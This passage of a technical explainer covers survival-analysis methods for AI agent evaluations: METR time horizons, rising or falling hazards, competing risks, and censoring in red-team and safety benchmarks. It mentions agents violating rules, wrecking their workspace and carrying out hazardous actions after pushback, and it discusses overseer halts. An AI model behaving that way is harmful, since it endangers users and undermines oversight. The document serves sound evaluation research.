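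The slow rate doesn't apply to the example with five task lengths. As the tester adds runs at the same five lengths, each estimate behaves like an ordinary proportion, with an error proportional to 1/√n. However, the data never show what happens at 90 minutes. *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (2012) puts the boundary between the two situations at a spacing between check times proportional to n^(−1/3). Check times closer together than that behave like a continuous range.

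### Choosing when to check

If the hazard is constant, a single check gives the most precise estimate at about 1.6 times the average time to failure, when 80% of runs have failed. The estimate then has 65% of the precision that exact failure times for all runs would give. A check at a tenth of the average time to failure gives only 9.5%, but recording exact failure times and stopping then would do no better, because few runs have failed by that point and most of the information is in how many failed.

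Exact times are much more valuable when the hazard may change. If every run is checked once, at hour 10, and half have failed, the data fit a steady hazard, a hazard confined to the first hour and a hazard confined to the last hour equally well. A tester who can't log failures continuously can vary the check times at random between runs, which fills in the curve at more points. Two agents being compared should have the same schedule, with checks concentrated at the times that matter for a decision, such as hour 4 if users will leave an agent alone for four hours.

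### Logging the first failed step

No published AI evaluation appears to use Turnbull's estimator or the interval-censored likelihood. The few that use survival analysis mostly track events that software can log at the exact step. Bogdanov and colleagues recorded the step at which an agent took the smaller reward, and *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) recorded the minute in which an agent announced that it was eating the marshmallow. Both could use Kaplan-Meier curves with right censoring.

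Ordinary mistakes are harder to time. Rahman and colleagues had two people independently mark the first mistake in every run, with a third settling disagreements. Agreement on the step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The runs averaged 28 steps in software engineering and 33 in computer use, and some had 200. Automated judges did much worse, with the best of six leading models finding the first mistake in 26.8% of the software-engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, although a small model trained on the human labels did better. Most of the times in a log of first mistakes from an off-the-shelf judge would therefore be wrong.

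The 184 step-labelled runs in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) all failed, so they can show where failures tend to start but not how often agents get past a given step. Datasets also define the event differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest step whose error causes the run to fail, which nobody can identify until the run is over. Rahman and colleagues judge a step on what the agent knew at the time, so a run can have an event and still succeed. That makes their labels more suitable for estimating a hazard, and their data also include runs with no mistake. But in about 43% of the failed runs, they found no single decisive mistake, so there was no exact step to record.

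Interval methods could use imperfect labels. If one annotator marks step 12 and another marks step 15, the analyst can record the failure as later than step 11 and no later than step 15, instead of choosing between the two labels. When a failure leaves a lasting trace, such as a missing file, a tester can find the exact step by inspecting only a few saved snapshots. The tester inspects the snapshot halfway through the run, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the failure, and so on. Eight inspections are enough for a run of 200 steps.

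## Does an agent's hazard rise or fall during a task?

Few researchers have logged the step at which agents go wrong, so most of the debate about how an agent's hazard changes during a task relies on final results from tasks of different lengths. If the hazard falls during a run, supervisors should watch the start most closely. If it rises, they should check long tasks more often toward the end or split them into shorter ones. Here the event is the agent's failure to complete its task, and time is measured as how long a skilled person would need for the same work.

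### METR's time horizon

The main data come from METR, a research nonprofit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists time horizons for leading models at success rates of 50% and 80%. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human, not the agent.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Some of the longest take eight hours or more, such as writing specialised graphics-processor code to speed up a trading program. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. For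 each agent, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length, which is the same as fitting the curve

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. With h = 2 hours and β = 0.8, for example, predicted success is 84% at 15 minutes, 50% at two hours and 25% at eight hours.

In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but models soon became too capable for that version too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the interval's width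 to the suite having too few very long tasks to separate the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Individual horizons also depend on analysts' choices. METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

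In survival analysis, these results are current-status data, because each run on a task of length t shows only whether the agent failed before t. METR's curve is then a log-logistic survival function with shape β.

The survival interpretation depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task of length t behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. An eight-hour task would then be a one-hour task followed by seven more hours of the same kind of work. METR's tasks make this doubtful, since the graphics-processor job is not a continuation of picking out shell scripts. The assumption can't be tested with this data, because no agent attempts the same task at two lengths.

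### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest survival model, in which the hazard is the same in every minute of human time. Success then falls exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. A constant hazard would make sense if a long task were a chain of equally risky subtasks that all had to succeed.

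The horizon for any other success rate q follows from setting 2^(−t/h) equal to q, which gives

t = h × (log q / log 0.5)

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord compared the curves only informally and called for a proper statistical test.

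The human results fitted the constant-hazard model less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% as the model's prediction for 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under a constant hazard, the success rate halves every 1.5 hours, which gives 0.4% at 12 hours, so the human results are much further from the model than Ord's figure implies.

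Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall, to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model, which means the hazard falls during a task. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the hazard at hour ten is 40% of the hazard at hour one. Hamilton took this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work and that people do so better, but warned that task length and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's data.

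Ord accepted the result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since adding a parameter to a formula never makes its best fit worse.

The change greatly affects forecasts at high success rates. Under a Weibull curve, the horizon for success rate q is

t = h × (log q / log 0.5)^(1/k)

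For q = 99%, the expression in brackets is 0.0145. The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% horizon when k = 1 and about 1/1,160 when k = 0.6. The table gives results from several curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
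| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 28 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 38 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 25% |

A falling hazard makes the agent better than Ord first thought on tasks beyond its 50% horizon and worse on short ones. But the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data almost equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for seven others. In the tails, the fitted curves can differ even more than those in the table. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under the log-logistic, and concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

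The third row of the table gives reason to doubt that these shapes describe what happens during a task. It implies that a person with an even chance of completing a ten-hour job is 99% reliable for only 0.4 seconds, which is implausible. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, people failed 13 of 249 attempts at tasks lasting 30 seconds or less. Such failures probably come from slips and misread questions, which can spoil a task of any length. Adding a fixed chance of a slip to a constant hazard concentrates failures at the start, so a Weibull fit would give a k below 1.

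### Why horizon curves can't show a falling hazard

Ord had noted another explanation, frailty, in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the pooled hazard falls, as it does when harmful requests differ in difficulty.

METR's own formula provides a simple example. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, and λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then the average of exp(−λt):

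∫ exp(−λt) × h × exp(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

The result is METR's curve with β = 1, whose hazard is 1/(h + t). With a horizon h of ten hours, the hazard falls from 10% per hour at the start to 5% per hour at hour ten, even though it is constant within each task. The long tasks that agents complete are mostly the ones with a low hazard.

Zhao's proof covers every β up to 1 and also extends to hazards that change during a task. If every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, and the hazards differ only by a constant multiplier, a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β. Likewise, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can come from any within-task shape of at least 0.6, including shapes well above 1. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard (a shape of 1), Zhao's Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates are therefore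 lower limits on the shape within tasks, and a lower limit of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard.

Suppose an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The horizon curve then shows the share of tasks at each length that the agent can solve, but it doesn't show when the agent fails during the tasks it can't solve.

A curve with β above 1 would be more informative, because under these assumptions only rising hazards can produce it. For a log-logistic curve, β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so most agents have a β of at most 1, which is uninformative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its β is almost exactly 1.

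Despite this ambiguity, the curve gives the chance that an agent will succeed on a random task of known length from the same suite. It doesn't show how risky the next hour is on a task that has gone well so far, because it can't distinguish an agent that has become less likely to fail from a task that was easier all along.

### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeated runs help because they share the task's difficulty. Suppose the runs are independent and a task has a constant hazard λ. One run succeeds at length t with probability exp(−λt), and two runs both succeed with probability

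exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−λ × 2t)

Under a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2t. For example, the chance that two runs both succeed at one hour equals the single-run chance at two hours. This holds for every λ, so it also holds after averaging over tasks, as long as the mix of hazards is the same at every length. For a Weibull hazard with shape k, the matching length is 2^(1/k) × t. When k = 2, the hazard rises and the matching length is 1.41t.

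The table shows the size of the effect for an agent with β = 0.8, on tasks at its 50% horizon.

| Hazard within each task | Matching length for a single run | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 2.4t | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2t | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1.4t | 43% |
| Every task always or never solved | t | 50% |

The more often two runs agree, the more the outcome depends on the task and the less on chance within a run. Under the prefix assumption, each task then has a fairly definite length at which the agent starts to fail, which is what a rising hazard means. The table also shows that a falling hazard would be hard to detect. With β = 0.8, k can't be below 0.8, so even the steepest fall lowers the chance of two successes by only three percentage points compared with a constant hazard.

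In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) grouped METR's runs by AI model and task, and found that in 83% of the groups, all runs succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if each run's chance of success depended only on the AI model and the task's length. Any difference in difficulty between tasks of the same length would also make a group's runs agree more often, so the 83% alone doesn't show that hazards rise. Testing whether they do requires comparing the level of agreement with the slope of the horizon curve.

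### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao made this comparison using METR's two public releases of run-level data, one with about 41,600 runs on 170 tasks and the other with about 24,000 runs on 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. For each AI model, Zhao fitted METR's curve to the single-run results, then found how far the curve had to shift to match the rate of double successes. This shift, measured in doublings of task length, equals 1/k. It is 1 if the hazard is constant, larger if the hazard falls and smaller if it rises.

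None of the main analyses produced a 95% interval entirely above 1. There were 626 across models and choices of data, plus 43 that used only runs started at different times. Because the analyses reuse the same runs, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent analyses would. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect falling hazards rather than evidence against them.

The pattern is more pronounced for the strongest agents, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes. Their median shift was 0.39 in the first release and 0.52 in the second. Two successes at length t were about as likely as one success at 1.3t and 1.4t, respectively. The table counts the agents whose whole interval was below 1, out of those for which Zhao could calculate a reliable interval.

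| Data included | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks, with equal weight | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

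The fifth row describes the most serious problem. For most tasks in the suite, METR has measured times from people who succeeded, but it uses expert estimates where it lacks usable measurements. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured times, none of the ten agents in the second release had an interval below 1, compared with nine when all tasks were included.

The smaller sample explains only part of this. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Losing that share of the tasks would ordinarily widen the intervals by about a fifth, which would still leave them below 1 for about seven of the ten agents. The estimates also changed. Across all eligible AI models in the second release, the median shift was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only.

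The combined figure is lower than either of its parts, although the third median covers only 13 models and the others cover 20. A changing mix of tasks could cause this. Cotra notes that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times. If tasks with estimated times are also harder for their stated length, success falls faster with length in the combined data than within either group, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao lists the mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but couldn't establish either.

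The result also depends on the runs being independent. Runs that METR launched together might share a server fault, which would make them agree for reasons unrelated to the task and push the estimate toward a rising hazard. The second row of the table addresses this by comparing only runs from batches that started at least an hour apart. The result held for all five agents in the first release. Only five of the ten agents in the second release had enough such pairs. Among those five, the result disappeared for Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude 4 Opus had no clear result with these pairs or with all pairs. Zhao also tested directly for extra agreement within batches and found none, but that test had at most a 13% chance of detecting a true extra correlation of 0.1. Overturning the results would take a larger correlation, between 0.26 and 0.77 depending on the agent.

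Zhao also assumes that the horizon curve is log-logistic. For o3 and GPT-5 in the first release, the fitted β is slightly above 1 (1.07 and 1.11), so the curve alone points to a rising hazard, though Zhao gives no margin of error for β. Allowing the curve to take any decreasing shape made the intervals so wide that they all included 1. But random error in the human times would probably make the shift look larger than it is, so correcting for it would strengthen the case for rising hazards.

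Even if all these assumptions hold, the result has two interpretations. Under the prefix assumption, agents become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because errors accumulate. Without it, a small shift may mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. METR's data fit both interpretations equally well.

### Is a minute of human time a steady clock?

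Nguyen and Fithian's main results bear on the second interpretation. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their first statistical model replaces the straight line in METR's regression with a flexible curve that can only rise and is the same for all the AI models. Their second comes from item response theory, the statistics of exam questions, and estimates each task's difficulty from the results of every AI model that attempted it. It also accounts for related tasks and for agreement between repeated runs.

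They tested both models on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Both predicted better on average, on all 12 measures of accuracy, than a version of METR's method that uses the same slope for every AI model.

The estimated difficulty barely changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly changes the horizons of older AI models, which are between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves are almost the same as METR's.

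If we treat the success rates as survival data, the flat stretch would mean that agents hardly ever fail between minutes 2 and 30 of a task. More likely, the suite's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for an AI model than its 2-minute ones. If so, a 30-minute task is not equivalent to a 2-minute task that runs for longer. Kwa and colleagues also report a jump in success rates at about one minute, where one set of tasks ends and another begins. Both patterns suggest that the apparent hazard depends partly on how METR assembled its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and success could turn flat or steep again as researchers add tasks longer than a day.

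### Making one task longer

An experiment can avoid these problems by lengthening a single task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, and the work is the same on every turn, so a 50-turn task is a 20-turn task with 30 more turns.

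The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant hazard would need to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that many failures, which is too high for near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. The hazard therefore rose for these models on this task. Differences between runs can't explain the increase, because they can only lower a pooled hazard.

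Sinha and colleagues identify two causes of falling accuracy. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones to control how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the longer text the model had to process. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning and found even in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

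Only the first cause can raise the hazard of a first mistake, because before that mistake the conversation contains no errors to imitate. Self-conditioning starts after the first mistake, so it matters for tasks that an agent can still complete after an error, where one error makes further errors more likely and recovery harder. The paper's plots of accuracy per turn include turns after a mistake, so accuracy falls faster than the hazard of a first mistake rises. For the models with more than 200 billion parameters, accuracy at turn 100 was nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that their first-mistake hazard hardly rose over the first 100 turns.

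Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of errors as after an error-free one. A separate test measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's hazard was constant, it was about 0.01% per number. Success rates at several lengths would show whether it was constant, because lists of random numbers differ little in difficulty, but the test gives only one length per model.

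Adding numbers is also much simpler than the work people give agents, which requires choosing among many actions and recovering from mistakes. Zhao proposes having an agent repeatedly attempt realistic tasks at several lengths, where each version is the start of the next longer one. Deliberately inserting errors, as Sinha and colleagues did, would then help distinguish the effects of task differences, earlier mistakes and the agent's ability to recover.

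## Runs that end in another way

An agent that has finished its task can no longer break a rule while doing it. Statisticians call such an ending a competing event, because it makes the event of interest impossible. A run stopped by a time limit is censored instead, because a violation might have come later. Red teaming has both kinds of ending. A tester's effort is censored when the money runs out, because ten more attempts might have succeeded. If the provider permanently closes the tester's account, that is a competing event, because the tester can no longer succeed with that account.

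When a run stops without a violation, the Kaplan-Meier estimate redistributes that run's weight among the runs still going. That makes sense for a run cut off by a time limit, but it treats a finished run as if it could still have a violation later.

### Cause-specific hazard and cumulative incidence

When a run can end in several ways, let T be the time of the first ending and J its type, for example J = 1 for a rule violation and J = 2 for finishing the task. The cause-specific hazard is the chance that the run ends in way k at step t, given that it has not ended before:

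h_k(t) = P(T = t, J = k | T ≥ t)

S(t) is now the probability that neither ending has happened by step t, so each step multiplies it by 1 − h₁(t) − h₂(t). The cumulative incidence is the probability that a run has ended in way k by step t:

F_k(t) = P(T ≤ t, J = k) = S(0)h_k(1) + S(1)h_k(2) + … + S(t − 1)h_k(t)

Each term is the chance that a run reaches a step without ending, times the chance that it then ends in way k at that step. At every t, F₁(t) + F₂(t) + S(t) = 1. One minus the cumulative incidence of violations therefore includes both the runs still going and the runs that finished without a violation.

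Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published the standard estimator in 1978. If n_u runs are at risk at step u and d_k(u) of them end in way k there, the Aalen-Johansen estimate of F_k(t) is the sum, over all steps u up to t, of

Ŝ(u − 1) × d_k(u)/n_u

Here Ŝ is the Kaplan-Meier estimate with every type of ending counted as an event. Censored runs leave the risk set as before.

### A hundred agent runs

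Suppose 100 agent runs start together. In the first hour, 10 runs violate a rule and then 40 finish. In the second hour, 10 of the remaining 50 violate a rule and the other 40 finish. The last two columns give the estimated share of runs with a violation.

| Step | Runs at risk | Ending | Ŝ afterwards | Aalen-Johansen | One minus Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1, first | 100 | 10 violate | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
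| Hour 1, then | 90 | 40 finish | 0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| Hour 2, first | 50 | 10 violate | 0.40 | 20% | 28% |
| Hour 2, then | 40 | 40 finish | 0 | 20% | 28% |

The Aalen-Johansen estimate adds 0.50 × 10/50, or 10 percentage points, in the second hour. Since no run was censored, the total is the observed share, 20 violations in 100 runs. If we treat finished runs as censored, Kaplan-Meier gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The extra eight points come from assuming that 20% of the 40 runs that finished in the first hour would have gone on to violate a rule, like the runs still going. If we instead treat runs with violations as censored, Kaplan-Meier gives 100% for completions, so the two supposed probabilities add up to 128%.

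The 20% is the figure to use for someone who will give the agent tasks like these and wants to know how often it will break a rule. The 28% is how often it would break one if no run could finish early and every run kept working for two hours. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan-Meier figure as the risk "as if nothing else could happen before".

The 28% figure for that world also assumes that the 40 finished runs would have had the same hazard as the rest, and the data can't test this. They may have had easier tasks. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the 40 would have violated a rule. Even an operator who gives the agent a new task as soon as it finishes can't rely on 28%. If each new task starts with the first hour's hazard of 10%, the share with a violation within two hours is 24%.

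The size of the gap depends on the order of events as well as their number. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) compares two invented groups of 100 patients, each with 30 relapses and 40 deaths without relapse. Kaplan-Meier gives a relapse risk of 50% if all the deaths come first, and the correct 30% if all the relapses come first. For agents, the error is therefore largest when violations come late, after many runs have finished.

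A plain proportion also gives 20% in the example, but only because no run was censored. Suppose a server fault stops 25 of the 50 remaining runs, chosen at random, at the end of the first hour, and 5 of the other 25 then violate a rule. The plain proportion falls to 15%, while one minus Kaplan-Meier still gives 28% and Aalen-Johansen still gives 20%. As *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019) explains, the plain proportion ignores censoring, one minus Kaplan-Meier ignores competing events, and Aalen-Johansen accounts for both.

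### Faster agents

A higher hazard per hour doesn't always mean more violations per task. If the hazards are constant, at a per hour for violations and b per hour for finishing, the cumulative incidence of violations is

F₁(t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)t))

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses this formula in the simplest version of its model of language-model answers, which can end right or wrong. As t grows, the share of runs with a violation approaches a/(a + b), so it depends on how fast the agent finishes as well as on how often it breaks rules.

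| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Violation hazard, per hour | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Finishing hazard, per hour | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Average time to either ending | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Violation within the first hour | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Violation before finishing | 10% | 4% |

The fast agent has twice the slow agent's hazard but works for a fifth as long, so it breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, compared with 10% for the slow agent. But the slow agent has the lower cumulative incidence for the first 2.2 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after one hour would conclude that it was safer.

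A safety measure can backfire for the same reason. Suppose an instruction to double-check everything halves the slow agent's finishing hazard to 0.09 and leaves its violation hazard unchanged. The share of tasks with a violation then rises from 10% to 18%, but a Cox regression on the violation hazard would show no effect. A report should therefore give the hazards of both finishing and violation.

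### Endings that are hard to classify

When the type of ending is less obvious, it counts as a competing event if it would also happen in the use that the estimate is meant to describe. It counts as censoring if it happens only because of how the tester set up the test.

A crash can be treated as censoring or as a competing event, depending on its cause. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. About 27% of the runs had infrastructure errors, such as an interrupted connection to the model's provider, and the researchers left them out. For a safety estimate, it would be better to censor these runs at the crash, which keeps the earlier steps and any violation in them. A bug in the agent's own software would also stop real runs, so such a crash is a competing event.

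Some crashes are themselves the failure being measured. *SABER*, a benchmark for coding agents unrelated to the forecasting method of the same name, ends a run when an error makes further work impossible. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that this typically happens after the agent has wrecked its own workspace. Censoring these runs would remove some of the worst failures from the count.

A run may end because it fills the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. This is a competing event if the finished product would stop there too. Many products instead summarise the earlier conversation and continue, so if the test harness stops where the product would continue, the run is censored. Terminal-Bench's standard harness summarises when little space is left, but Buchanan and colleagues had to make it do so earlier for two models because some summaries came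 too late to leave room for another turn.

A refusal that ends the task is a competing event, provided that nothing harmful came first. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests with risky consequences, applies the same condition to an agent that stops to ask the user, giving it credit only if it has taken no unsafe action before. But some refusals aren't final. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, the tester pushes back after a refusal and records whether the model then carries out the hazardous action. If real users can insist, a run stays in the risk set after the first refusal, and a test that stops there censors it. A test that stops when the agent asks the user a question also censors the run, since in real use someone would answer.

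Whether to treat an overseer's halt as a competing event or as censoring depends on what the tester is evaluating. If the same oversight will be in place after release, the halt is a competing event, and the cumulative incidence describes the agent and overseer together. To estimate what the agent would do unsupervised, the tester has to treat the halt as censoring, which biases the estimate if overseers tend to step in just before something goes wrong.

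A run often continues after a violation. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with a user's files and tools, 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs (97%) still completed the task. The tester therefore needs to record when the first violation occurs, even if the run continues.

### What published counts show

Few agent evaluations report how their runs ended, but *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does. It tested seven models on the same 306 tasks in professional engineering software, with limits of 100 to 300 turns and five hours. The table shows how the 1,506 failed runs ended, leaving out seven that failed because of problems with the evaluation. The tasks are ordinary engineering work, so the nearest thing to a refusal is an agent that declares failure.

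| Model | Declared the task complete | Turn limit | Five-hour limit | Declared failure | Desktop closed or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 124 | 32 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 126 | 94 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87 | 131 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 68 | 155 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55 | 137 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
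| All | 712 | 706 | 37 | 48 | 3 |

If the event of interest is a correct result, mistakenly declaring the task complete and giving up are both competing events. The 743 runs that reached a limit, 49% of the failures, are censored. The share ranges from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 75% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If every censored run would have succeeded with more time, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would rise from 38.6 to about 46 out of 100, and DeepSeek's from 25.9 to about 80. DeepSeek would probably gain far less than that, but its published score is still a much poorer guide than GPT-5.6 Sol's to what the model could do with a larger budget.

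Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of more time directly. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench had timed out. With up to 32 times the original limit, the slower of two harnesses closed most of a 20-point gap when running GPT-5.4, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five points. Of the timed-out runs that were graded, 11.8% passed because the agent had already done what the task required.

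Dropping unfinished runs creates a different problem, because the scores then describe only runs that finish. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, discards any attempt interrupted by a timeout or technical failure and repeats the task until one attempt runs to the end. The mathematics answers collected by Jiang and colleagues, 13,870 from each model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, show how misleading such scores can be.

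| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Reached the limit | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 88.2% | 97.7% |

The two models look equally good among finished answers, but Qwen3.5 9B answered correctly within the limit nine percentage points less often because nearly 10% of its answers were still unfinished.

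Safety rates can be just as sensitive to how unusual endings are treated. *ShellBench* (2026) ran agents 53,100 times on everyday tasks. 8,340 runs failed a safety criterion, 21,197 failed only on correctness, 23,552 passed and 11 were unresolved. The benchmark used failure on every criterion, including any safety criteria, to identify 711 runs as having left no files. Average safety-failure rates ranged from 14.5% to 17.5% across harnesses with those runs included and from 14.3% to 14.7% without them, so nearly all of the apparent difference in safety between harnesses came from about 1% of the runs. An empty folder alone is not evidence that the agent did anything unsafe. If a harness fault stopped the run before the agent did anything, the run should count as censored at the start. If the agent gave up, that is a competing event.

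## When the reason for stopping is connected with failure

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is reliable only if the censored cases would have fared about as well as those that continued. But testers often stop because a request looks hopeless or a run looks dangerous.

### Independent and informative censoring

Let x stand for what the tester has recorded about a case, such as its harm category. Censoring is independent if, for every step t and every x,

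P(T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t, x) = P(T = t | T ≥ t, x)

The left side is the hazard among cases still under observation. The right side is the hazard among all cases that have not had the event, including those the tester has stopped watching. If the two sides differ, the censoring is informative.

An ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve doesn't use x, so it is correct only if the equation holds without x. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, calls this stronger condition random censoring. It gives the example of a cancer study in which tumour grade affects both survival and the chance that a patient drops out. A single curve for all patients would be wrong, but separate curves for each grade would be right if, within a grade, dropping out were unrelated to survival.

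Topol uses the term differently, calling the censoring in the ten-attempt experiment "informative" because a model that resists every attempt has given evidence of robustness. Any censored observation gives such evidence, and the likelihood already accounts for it through the factor S(10). In its technical sense, the term refers to the reason for stopping. Every prompt in the experiment had the same preset limit, so the time at which a prompt would have broken couldn't affect when testing stopped. The censoring was therefore independent, and the experiment's survival curves are valid in this respect.

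*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) correctly treats a fixed step limit as independent censoring, because the harness sets the limit regardless of how the agent behaves. A run that ends because the harness couldn't read the agent's command is different, since malformed output suggests that the agent was struggling. The paper leaves such runs out of its scores but reports how often they occur, which readers need to know to judge how much is missing.

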